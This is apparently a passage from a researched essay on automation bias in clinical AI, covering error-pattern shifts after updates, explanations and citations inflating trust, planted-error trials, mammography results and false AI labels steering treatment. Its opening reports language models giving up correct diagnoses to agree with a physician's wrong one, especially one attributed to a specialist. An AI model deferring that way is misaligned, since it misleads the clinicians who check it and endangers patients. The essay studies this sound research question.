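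Unlike the flight computer, a conversational aid can make errors that depend on the user's own errors. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) describes tests in which a supposed physician disagreed with a model's diagnosis and proposed a wrong one. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5 shifted most when the wrong diagnosis supposedly came from a specialist in the field. A senior physician who checks an aid by telling it what they think may therefore find that it agrees with their mistake, and they could predict this only if they knew they were wrong.

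### When an update moves the errors

Knowledge of an aid's weak spots can also go out of date. Suppose a hospital's software reads 1,000 scans, 100 of them from newborns. The old version is wrong on 80 of the newborn scans and 20 of the other 900, so it is right 90% of the time. The physicians have learned this. They read every newborn scan themselves, with 90% accuracy, and follow the software on the rest. The hospital then installs a version that makes only half as many errors:

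| Version | Errors on 100 newborn scans | Errors on 900 other scans | Software alone | Physicians with their old habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 | 20 | 90% | 97% |
| New, errors spread evenly | 5 | 45 | 95% | 94.5% |
| New, errors mostly in newborns | 40 | 10 | 95% | 98% |

In the second row, the hospital does worse with the better software because the physicians are still guarding against errors that have mostly gone, while errors on other scans have more than doubled. They could stop reading the newborn scans, but that would bring them to only 95%, below the old 97%. The new version in the third row is just as accurate as the one in the second, but the physicians' knowledge remains useful, so updating isn't harmful in itself.

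There is little direct evidence of how often this happens in practice. Sarter and Woods surveyed pilots who were flying with three slightly different versions of the flight software, and 54 reports concerned problems with entering data. Most often, the computer rejected a new altitude restriction that pilots tried to enter during the approach, because the versions required different formats. This sometimes contributed to the aircraft breaking its altitude limits. Being wrong about what the computer will accept is less serious than being wrong about when to believe it, but the cause was the same. The pilots had learned one version and were using another.

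A better model's remaining errors may also be harder to teach users to predict. Stringham and colleagues sorted school mathematics problems by the skill they required and looked for skills on which a model failed at least one time in three. GPT-3.5 had five such skills and GPT-4o had one. Warning users about them would have covered 37.6% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 11.2% of GPT-4o's. The drop is partly due to the fixed cutoff, since a more accurate model will fail that often on fewer skills. But users need a cutoff too, because they are unlikely to remember a long list of topics on which the aid fails one time in fifty.

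Vafa and colleagues found in 2024 that when mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it, because its success on other questions had led people to expect too much of it.

### Do explanations help?

If people can't learn an aid's weak spots from experience, having the aid explain its answers might help, but it can also make people overconfident. In the second half of their experiment, Hong and Roth showed the volunteers GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. The volunteers' accuracy at guessing its next answer rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people anticipate the model. But the gain was only about 15 more correct guesses out of 700, which could well be chance, and it was much too small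 to justify the rise in confidence. One volunteer read that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, concluded that it would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct guess to a wrong one.

Tests on newer models mostly use other AI models in place of people. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), five AI models tried to predict how another model would respond to altered inputs. That model's ordinary explanations didn't help them. Training it to explain itself better helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the trained explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. How far this applies to people is unclear. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that an AI predictor can bypass the explanation altogether, and in Hong and Roth's experiment the AI judge agreed with the volunteers' guesses only about 60% of the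 time.

The best evidence from medicine comes from a study of drug choice. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, gave 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital 15 written cases each, with five possible drugs per case. The students divided 100 points among the drugs according to how likely each was to be right. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was right 73% of the time, and divided the points again. Half the students saw only the recommendation, and the others also saw the reasoning behind it.

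Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. Since the advice was usually right, the overall effect was a gain of 3.3 points. If the two effects stayed the same size, explanations would raise average accuracy with any aid that is right more than 44% of the time. But they made the students worse at catching wrong advice, which is the main reason for having a person check it. Students who were competent and suitably unsure of themselves lost the most accuracy when the advice was wrong, 12.4 points, though results for subgroups are less certain than the main finding.

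Khanna and colleagues attribute this to the way language models write. A person who is guessing tends to hesitate or hedge, and listeners notice. A language model explains a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so readers can't tell from the quality of the explanation whether the answer is right, but they judge by it anyway. Explaining wrong advice did more harm when people were also shown the model's probabilities, although these might be expected to make them more careful.

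Citations may have a similar effect on qualified physicians. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions before and after seeing a language model's answer. When the physicians were initially wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one. When they were initially right and the model was wrong, they resisted its answer 92% of the time without a citation and 35% of the time with one.

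When advice came with a citation, the physicians were readier to accept it and worse at telling good advice from bad. Their sensitivity, in signal detection terms, fell from about 1.0 to 0.35. However, they did not see the same answers with and without a citation, so the cited questions may have been harder to judge. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) also concludes that fluent language and citations can hide factual errors from users.

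An AI agent looks things up and runs calculations as it works, and its reasoning trace records these steps, so the user can see what it found as well as its argument. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians compared traces from OpenAI's o3 model, with and without its tools, on 315 cases taken from exams and textbooks. They preferred the trace with tools in 84% of all cases and in 90% of those about treatment.

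In one example, a woman with poorly controlled asthma had a dangerously fast heartbeat. Without tools, the model recommended adenosine, the usual first choice. When it had tools, it looked up a guideline, found that adenosine can cause severe breathing problems in patients like her, and recommended verapamil instead. A physician who saw a record of these steps could check the guideline and the patient's history instead of relying on the model.

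But Yan and colleagues measured whether physicians liked the traces, not whether the traces helped them foresee or catch errors. They report that physicians sometimes relied on the agent when it was wrong, which they define as ranking a wrong answer first among three models' answers. This is a weak measure of over-reliance because the physicians had to rank one answer first even if all three were wrong, and nobody had to treat a patient based on that answer.

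### Evidence to check, or an argument to believe

Human-factors researchers are more hopeful about transparency. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, argues that it can reduce the harm when automation fails while keeping the benefits when it works. The main support comes from experiments with 48 people who had experience in air traffic control. They used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart, and for several sessions its advice was always right. Then it recommended a manoeuvre that would have sent one aircraft into the path of another. Half of the participants had an extra display showing the aircraft from the side, with their altitudes. Participants did worse on this first failure than when the aid was right, but the drop was much smaller for those with the extra display.

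The controllers and the medical students received different kinds of help, which may be why their results look opposite. Wickens uses "transparency" both for an explanation of what the automation is doing and for a clear view of the raw data it works from. The controllers received raw data through a side view of traffic that their usual radar screen showed only from above. The side view gave them facts they had lacked, as an indicator of climb or descent would have done for the crew of the *Vincennes*. It even helped a little when the aid was right. The students all had the patient's full details from the start, so the explanation added only an argument for the drug the model had already picked.

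The errors also differed in how easy they were to see. A controller could see the second aircraft by looking at the side view, whatever the aid recommended, but a student who didn't know which drug suits a patient with high triglycerides couldn't see the mistake in a well-written argument for the wrong one. The students got only 62% of similar questions right on a test before the experiment, so many of them knew too little to check the model's reasoning. Timing may also matter. The controllers met a single failure after a long run of perfect advice, when they were presumably checking least, while the students received wrong advice in about a quarter of their cases.

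There are too many differences to be sure which one explains the results. The most plausible explanation is whether the display lets the operator check the advice against something that doesn't depend on the aid. If so, a CT viewer that opens the original images at the suspect region should help more than a paragraph about why the software suspects a bleed. An agent's trace may or may not help, because a link to a guideline is evidence only for a physician who opens it.

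## How often do physicians follow wrong diagnostic advice?

Physicians who doubt an aid's advice can usually check it elsewhere. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), a trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues, tested how well this protects physicians in Pakistan from a language model's mistakes. The trial took place in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to judge a model's output critically.

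Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their usual reference sources and read optional recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For 22 physicians, the recommendations were free of errors. For the other 22, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each came from. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

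| Average score | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The reasoning score covers the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. According to a copy of the trial's registry entry on MedPath, the best diagnosis earned 18 points and a reasonable alternative earned 9, so the score for the top diagnosis is not simply the share of correct answers.

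Both averages include the three cases in which everyone could see sound advice. If the planted errors did no damage outside their own cases, the loss on those cases was about twice as large, or 28 points for diagnostic reasoning. But this is the gap between wrong advice and right advice, since no group worked without advice. Suppose that physicians without advice would have scored 70% on the three cases with planted errors, that right advice raised this to 85%, and that wrong advice lowered it to 57%. Then 15 of the 28 points would be missed help, and only 13 would be harm. The trial can't show how the real gap divides. It also can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it, though 20 hours of training clearly didn't make these physicians immune to wrong advice.

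### Mammograms and chest X-rays

An older experiment made the same kind of comparison and found a much larger gap. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

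| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Choosing between neighbouring BI-RADS grades is often a judgement call, and the radiologists chose the wrong grade about a fifth of the time even when the AI suggested the right one. Some of them would therefore have missed the correct grade even without a wrong suggestion. Experience mattered little when the suggestions were right, with a difference of under three points between the least and the most experienced radiologists. That gap was about 23 points wider when the suggestions were wrong, so a hospital that saw only its radiologists' assisted readings would not have discovered it until the software failed.

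To tell whether wrong advice makes diagnoses worse or only fails to improve them, researchers need to know how accurate clinicians are without advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, measured this in an experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and test results, and judged how likely each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They had no AI for two cases, a reasonably accurate model for three, and a deliberately biased model for three. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

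Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 points, and the biased models lowered it by 11.3 points. This drop is better evidence of harm than the gap in the Pakistani trial, because these clinicians did worse with the biased models than they had without AI.

Half of the participants also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. For the model that was detecting old age, the map highlighted features such as low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia and should have revealed the bias. Yet participants who saw the maps were only 2.3 points more accurate with the biased models, and the interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the maps may have made no difference. Two-thirds of participants had not known that AI could be biased by patients' demographics, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces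 diagnostic accuracy*. They may have seen the highlighted bones without realising that the model was biased.

### Pathologists against the clock

An editorial published with Jabbour and colleagues' results warned that time pressure would probably make such errors worse. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested this with 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists and most with more than 15 years of experience. Participants estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this number because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells, and the patient may then get the wrong treatment.

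Participants made estimates from 20 images alone, and two weeks later did the same with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit. The AI was a working model that made its own mistakes. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and considerably off on the rest, because most of them came from collections other than the one it was trained on.

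Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one common kind of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the participant had switched to the AI's side of that threshold. In 29 cases this corrected a mistake, and in 38 it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Rosbach and colleagues report the share of harmful switches, about 7% of the 560 estimates, as the rate of automation bias, and note that earlier studies in other specialties found rates between 6% and 11%.

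Participants could only make this error when their own first estimate was right and the AI was wrong, so the rate per opportunity must be higher than 7%. But people don't always give the same estimate when they see an image twice, and the study had no second round without the AI to show how many of the 38 would have changed from right to wrong anyway.

The AI still made estimates more accurate on average. It reduced their typical distance from the true percentage from 13.6 points to 11.7 without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 under time pressure. Yet more of the changes across the 25% line were harmful than helpful. This is possible because a change affects the decision about sequencing only if it crosses that line, so a small shift from 24% to 26% can alter the decision even though a larger improvement from 70% to 60% can't.

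Participants gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own earlier estimate (0.44 against 0.55). Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, the influence of a number on a later judgement. If a pathologist would have estimated 20% and the AI estimates 40%, weighting them equally gives 30%, and the sample passes the threshold. It is less clear whether this is a bias. Averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is sensible, and participants gave the AI less weight, though still some, when its figure was poor.

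With the ten-second limit, reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 0 means ignoring its figure and 1 means adopting it. Harmful changes were equally common with and without the limit, at 19 out of 280 in each condition. Those made under the limit were on average further from the truth, by 27.8 points compared with 19.4, but with only 19 widely scattered cases in each condition, that difference could be chance. A countdown also doesn't closely resemble the time pressure pathologists normally face, which comes from the slides still waiting. There is therefore reasonable evidence that time pressure increases reliance on the aid, but only weak evidence that it makes errors worse.

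### Danish physicians who ignored the AI

All these experiments tested whether physicians follow an aid too readily. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, could also have detected this, but mostly found that physicians did not follow the aid readily enough. They surveyed 372 primary care physicians in Denmark, from more than a fifth of the country's clinics, about invented patients who might have a urinary tract infection.

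Huang and colleagues asked physicians to estimate the probability of an infection in each of six patients, first from the symptoms and background, then again after seeing a positive or negative test result. For some physicians, the result came from a urine dipstick, a test they use routinely. For the others, it came from a hypothetical AI tool that drew on the patient's records. The researchers told both groups that their test detected 80% of infections and correctly cleared 60% of patients without one. With either test, a positive result therefore doubles the odds of an infection (80% ÷ 40%), and a negative result cuts them to a third (20% ÷ 60%).

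The dipstick moved physicians' estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average. The AI moved them 7.6 points less, a 41% reduction. The AI's average combines physicians who responded to it with those who hardly did. In the AI group, 34.1% changed their estimate by less than three points for at least four of the six patients, compared with 6.7% for the dipstick.

From the weights that Huang and colleagues estimated, one can work out where an average physician would end up after starting at 50%:

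| Result | Correct probability | After a dipstick | After the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

Physicians gave a positive AI result nearly as much weight as it deserved. Most of the under-trust came after a negative AI result, shown in the last row. Danish physicians learn in training that this dipstick is better at ruling an infection out than at confirming one, and their estimates reflected that. They had no such rule for the AI, although its stated accuracy was identical, and they changed their estimates by about the same amount whether its result was positive or negative. Even physicians who responded to the AI gave its negative results too little weight. Physicians were therefore less likely to drop a planned antibiotic after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

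Physicians who ignored the AI tended to work in clinics that held more consultations by phone and fewer by email and video. They did not differ detectably from the others in age, how well they prescribed, or familiarity with generative AI. In free-text answers, they more often expressed general doubts, such as "I don't trust AI yet", or complained that they couldn't see how the tool worked. Nobody mentioned legal liability, though Danish physicians have little reason to fear lawsuits.

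Giving the AI somewhat less weight than the dipstick may have been justified, because a dipstick adds a new fact about the patient's urine, while a prediction from the patient's records partly repeats what the physician has already taken into account. But this overlap can't explain why physicians ignored the AI completely, and another part of the experiment makes it doubtful that they were reasoning this way. Physicians saw three more patients, this time with both results. Some learned that the AI's prediction already included the dipstick, so the dipstick added little or nothing. Others learned that the two were independent. The first group should have changed their estimates by about 7 points less than the second, but the two groups changed them by nearly the same amount. So physicians who gave the AI too little weight on its own counted the same evidence twice when the prediction already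 included the dipstick.

Other evidence also suggests that physicians leave good advice unused. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave some physicians access to GPT-4 and limited the others to conventional resources. Sánchez's (2026) review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that physicians scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have distrusted its answers, or they may have lacked the skill to ask it the right things. Either way, GPT-4 is now very old, and a physician who makes equally little use of a current model is giving up more.

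### What could reconcile these results

Physicians can follow a lot of wrong advice and still trust an aid too little. Rosbach and colleagues' participants seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted them, whether the AI was right or wrong. They switched to the AI's side in only 67 of 560 estimates, but when they did, they were wrong more often than right. Berger and colleagues found a similar combination in their ten datasets. If physicians can't tell good advice from bad, making them trust the aid more or less only replaces one kind of error with the other.

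The experiments also measured different things under different conditions:

| Experiment | Form of the advice | Physician's own answer recorded first? | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | Written recommendation | No | Half wrong advice against all right advice | 14 points lower |
| Dratsch and colleagues | A BI-RADS grade | No | Wrong against right advice | 37 to 60 points lower |
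| Jabbour and colleagues | Ratings for three diseases | No | Biased advice against no advice | 11 points lower |
| Rosbach and colleagues | A percentage, with cells marked | Yes, two weeks earlier | With AI against without | 7% of estimates changed from right to wrong |
| Huang and colleagues | "Positive" or "negative" | Yes, moments earlier | AI against dipstick | Estimates moved 41% less |

The Danish patients were invented and had no true diagnosis, so the experiment couldn't measure how many wrong predictions the physicians would have followed. They would presumably have followed fewer wrong predictions than wrong dipstick results. A patient who has an infection but gets a false negative is safer with a physician who still thinks the chance of infection is 35% than with one who thinks it is 23%.

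Researchers have studied experience more than any other explanation. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each, and 34 of those studies looked at expertise. Of ten studies that recorded what clinicians did, five found that experts went along with the AI less often than non-experts, and five found no clear relationship. Two studies found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice, which agrees with Dratsch and colleagues' results. In Rosbach and colleagues' data, the most experienced group's reliance on the AI was about 0.18 lower than the least experienced group's, on the scale from 0 to 1.

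Yet experts didn't consistently benefit more or less from an aid than non-experts did. Nine studies found that AI helped both groups about equally, six that it helped non-experts more, and two that it helped experts more. Jackson and colleagues offer a sensible explanation. Experts accept less advice, which helps them when the advice is wrong and hurts them when it is right, so the net effect depends on how good they are compared with the aid. As a group, clinicians who stand to gain least from an aid also trust it least, which is roughly as it should be, but individual clinicians often can't tell which recommendations to reject. Experience doesn't explain the Danish results very well, though, because physicians' age wasn't clearly related to whether they used the AI.

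The difficulty of the task probably matters too. Primary care physicians constantly see urinary infections and have a settled way of handling them, whereas estimating the share of tumour cells by eye is unreliable, even among pathologists. Jackson and colleagues found that clinicians who were less confident in their first decision were more likely to switch to the AI's. A physician who has little idea of the answer has good reason to take advice but can't check it.

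The advice also differed greatly in form. The Danish tool returned a single word and left the diagnosis to the physician, while ChatGPT named a diagnosis and gave reasons for it. In one study that Jackson and colleagues cover, clinicians agreed with the AI more when it gave instructions than when it neutrally described its findings. Similarly, medical students became worse at catching a language model's mistakes when they read its reasoning about drugs.

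The influence of the advice may also depend on what else the physician had to go on. The Danish physicians had just written down their own estimate when the AI's result appeared, and may have felt bound to it. The pathologists had given theirs two weeks before and had probably forgotten the number. In the mammography experiment, the radiologists could see the suggested grade when they looked at the image. The advice influenced the Danish physicians least and the radiologists most, which fits this explanation, but independent evidence is clearly not enough by itself. The clinicians who judged respiratory failure had the X-ray, the examination and the laboratory results, and the biased model still misled them. Evidence protects physicians who are more confident in their own interpretation of it than in the machine's conclusion.

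Asking for the physician's answer first may also have a drawback. In one study in the review, clinicians performed better when they saw the aid's advice before making their own assessment. That would make sense if the aid was better than they were, since people who have already committed to an answer will reject more of the aid's right answers as well as more of its wrong ones.

No experiment varied all these conditions, and comparing separate experiments can't show which mattered most. The form of the advice and how fresh the physician's own judgement was seem to fit the differences between experiments best. The evidence is also narrow. Of the 45 studies, 26 were surveys, 17 took place in simulated settings, and only two observed clinicians in real practice. Twelve used a pretend AI whose answers the researchers had written, and only one tracked clinicians' use of an aid over time.

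### From planted errors to patients

Experimenters plant errors because they want to know what happens when the aid is wrong. A hospital that is thinking of buying the aid also needs to know how often that will be. If *e* is the share of cases with wrong advice, then compared with working alone

average effect = (1 − *e*) × gain from good advice − *e* × loss from bad advice

In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, the standard model raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased models lowered it by 11.3. Half of the cases with AI had a biased model, so the average effect was a loss of 4.2 points. If only one case in 50 had had a biased model, the average effect would have been a gain of 2.6 points. At about one in five, the gains and losses would cancel out. This calculation assumes that the effect of each type of model stays fixed, although people probably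 check less when errors are rare.

A field trial avoids the calculation by measuring the result directly. In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their screening mammograms read either by two radiologists, which is the standard procedure, or with the support of AI. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in January 2026, and Sánchez gives the figures from this and an earlier report on the same trial:

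| Outcome | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that surfaced between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Any automation bias among these radiologists did not cancel out the benefit. If they had often cleared mammograms with visible tumours because the software flagged nothing, more cancers should have been diagnosed before the next screening. Slightly fewer were, although that difference could be due to chance.

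Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by all cancers found at or between screenings, which for the AI group is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Per 1,000 women, the AI group had 1.4 more cancers found at screening but only 0.2 fewer found between screenings. So most of the gain in sensitivity comes from tumours that would not otherwise have been diagnosed before the next screening. Some of these would have become dangerous later, so finding them early may save lives, but others might never have caused any trouble. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, so we can't tell from it how many were of each kind.

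The trial also doesn't show how often a radiologist followed the software into a mistake. That would require knowing what the same radiologist would have decided about the same image without the AI. Missed cancers are also scarce. Fewer than one woman in 100 in the trial had a cancer found at screening or before the next screening, and the software missed only some of those. Researchers get around this scarcity by including many more cancers in an experiment. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), half of the mammograms came from women with the disease. But a radiologist who finds cancer in every second image may look harder than one who goes a whole morning without seeing any.

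The Swedish results apply to the software, radiologists and error rate in that trial. If an update or a new scanner made the software miss twice as many tumours, a hospital would need to know how many of the missed tumours its radiologists would still catch. It couldn't learn that from a favourable average recorded while the software worked well, whereas an experiment with planted errors is at least an attempt to measure it.

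## Does leaving the treatment choice to the physician preserve the physician's judgment?

A wrong diagnosis harms a patient mainly by leading to the wrong treatment or to none. One common safeguard is therefore to leave the choice of treatment to the physician. The software may sort patients into classes, rank the possible drugs or suggest one, but no treatment begins until the physician orders it.

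Leaving the treatment choice to the physician differs from Patriot's automatic mode because a software error can affect the patient only through a physician's decision. The physician may also have information the software lacks, such as which side effect the patient would find hardest to live with.

So far this is true by design. But reserved choice is a safeguard only if the physician also catches the software's errors, which is a prediction about behaviour. It needs at least four premises:

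- *Time.* The physician has long enough to think about the case before acting.
- *Independent evidence.* The physician has some information about the right treatment that doesn't come from the aid.
- *Ability to spot errors.* The physician can tell from that information that the advice is wrong.
- *Freedom to disagree.* Rejecting the advice is possible and doesn't cost the physician much.

All four conditions have to hold in the same case. If each held independently in 90% of the cases where the advice was wrong, the physician could correct only 66% of the errors. The conditions probably tend to fail together, because a crowded ward leaves less time to think and makes disagreeing more of a nuisance. That would raise the 66% somewhat, but more of the uncorrected errors would happen on the busiest nights.

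### Sixty patients with false labels

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians notice from their own patients' results that an aid has misclassified those patients. They recruited 241 physicians through Prolific, an online survey platform, and analysed the answers of the 223 who passed the attention checks.

Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease, Lyndsay syndrome. The instructions described the drug as still under development and unproven. An AI system had supposedly labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as "lowly sensitive". For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, the physician rated how well the drug worked for each group, from 0 (completely ineffective) through 50 (moderately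 effective) to 100.

The labels had no bearing on the drug's effect. In Experiment 1, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the right rating was 50 for both groups. In Experiment 2, with 118 other physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the right rating was 0.

| | Exp. 1, "high" | Exp. 1, "low" | Exp. 2, "high" | Exp. 2, "low" |
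|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Average rating of the drug | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In both experiments, physicians gave the drug far more often to the patients with the favourable label, and came to believe that it worked better for those patients. In Experiment 1, the average physician withheld a useful drug from about 13 of the 30 "low" patients. About seven more of those 13 would have recovered if they had received it.

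### How the label produces its own evidence

Why didn't the results correct the physicians? Part of the answer is that their prescriptions determined which results they saw. From the average treatment rates, one can work out what a typical physician would have observed:

| Expected per 30 patients | Exp. 1, "high" | Exp. 1, "low" | Exp. 2, "high" | Exp. 2, "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, and recovered | 18.8 of 26.8 | 11.7 of 16.7 | 16.4 of 23.5 | 7.7 of 11.0 |
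| Untreated, and recovered | 0.6 of 3.2 | 2.7 of 13.3 | 4.6 of 6.5 | 13.3 of 19.0 |
| All recoveries | 65% | 48% | 70% | 70% |

In Experiment 1, a physician who compared recoveries under the two labels would have seen 65% against 48% and concluded that the AI was right. But the whole difference arose because the physician had treated more of the "high" patients. The informative comparison is between treated and untreated patients with the same label, but a physician saw only about three untreated "high" patients, too few to show how that group fared without the drug.

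In Experiment 2 the overall recovery rates were equal, so they couldn't mislead anyone, but the number of apparent successes differed. A physician would remember about 16 patients who took the drug and got better with the favourable label, and 8 with the other. Psychologists call the resulting belief in the drug a causal illusion. It is common when most patients recover anyway, which is why Vinas and colleagues chose a high recovery rate.

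Skewed evidence can't be the full explanation, though. The typical physician in Experiment 2 left 19 "low" patients untreated and saw 13 of them recover. That was more than enough to raise doubts about the drug, yet the physician still rated it at 47. Between the two experiments, the drug's true effect fell from 50 points to zero, while the average ratings fell by only 2 and 4 points. The close match between the rating of 51 in Experiment 1 and the true effect therefore looks like luck. Physicians seem to have rated the drug largely by its label and by how often they saw treated patients recover.

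The physicians who treated more of the "low" patients also rated the drug higher for them (correlations of 0.40 in Experiment 1 and 0.57 in Experiment 2). Giving a drug often may make it seem effective, or physicians who came to believe in the drug may have given more of it. The design can't distinguish between these explanations.

### How far the false labels generalise

It isn't clear how much the results depended on the labels coming from an AI. In Experiment 1, physicians who rated the AI as more reliable did not follow its labels detectably more than the others, and neither did those with a better opinion of AI in general. An earlier version of the task, with anonymous internet users and labels that were not described as AI-based, produced the same pattern. No group in either experiment worked without labels or with labels from a colleague. The results may apply to labels from any source,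 but a hospital about to install software that produces thousands of them would still have reason for concern.

The participants reported their own profession, and the task included no medical history or other illnesses and allowed only two actions. Nobody told them whether the AI had been tested, and they probably assumed it had. Vinas and colleagues concede that following the labels may have been a sensible response to an unfamiliar disease. Physicians learn to respect established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and a single physician's patients are usually weaker evidence than the studies behind a protocol.

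That defence works well for the first few patients, but less well for the final ratings, when the physicians had seen 60 outcomes and rated how effective the drug had been. Physicians would also find a false label harder to detect in practice than in this experiment, because real patients take weeks to recover, get better or worse for many reasons at once, and sometimes never come back.

The experiments are most relevant to the premise that physicians have evidence independent of the aid. The recoveries did not come from the aid, but the aid influenced whom the physicians treated, and so which recoveries they saw. Evidence that a physician collects while following an aid's advice is therefore only partly independent of the aid.

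### The menu and the choice

The number of options an aid lists can also influence a free choice. In *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025) gave 402 US primary care physicians two written cases in an online survey. In one, a patient with back pain asked for more oxycodone, an opioid. When the physician began the order, a simulated alert suggested an anti-inflammatory drug instead. In the other, the plan was to refer a patient with hip pain to a surgeon, and the alternative was to make the referral and also try a new anti-inflammatory.

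Half of the physicians saw one alternative in each case. The others saw two for the hip case and two, three or four for the back case, all of them anti-inflammatories with similar benefits and risks.

| Chose an alternative | One offered | Two or more offered |
|---|---|---|
| Both cases together | 44% | 62% |
| Back pain | 30.5% | 56.4% |
| Hip | 57.5% | 67.8% |

With a second anti-inflammatory on the list for a patient with back pain, the share of physicians who gave up the opioid rose by 26 percentage points, even though the second drug was much like the first and added hardly any medical reason to do so. Altinger and colleagues suggest that physicians mentally sort the options into groups, and that a group with more entries stands out more or looks like a recommendation. Random clicking would also produce more alternatives from a longer list, but then the share should have kept rising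 from two options to four, and it stayed between 55% and 59%.

An influential older experiment by Donald Redelmeier and Eldar Shafir found the opposite. In their version of the hip case, the share of physicians choosing an alternative fell from 47% to 28% when they saw two drugs instead of one, supposedly because a harder choice made them stick with the existing plan. A later attempt to replicate this failed. The new trial is larger and adds a second case, but its two groups differed noticeably in gender (58% of the physicians who saw one alternative were women, against 41% of the others), and all its patients were invented. A hospital can be fairly confident that the number of alternatives listed affects what physicians choose, but much less confident about the direction of the effect.

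Altinger and colleagues regard the effect as useful, since guidelines discourage opioids for back pain. The same effect could presumably favour a worse drug if someone drew up the list badly. Their trial can't show whether physicians would resist, because its cases deliberately included only reasonable options. It does show that physicians can be steered a lot even when they are formally free to disagree. Every physician could keep the original plan with one click, yet about a quarter of them apparently chose differently in the back-pain case because of how many alternatives were on the screen.

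### Physicians who change their minds

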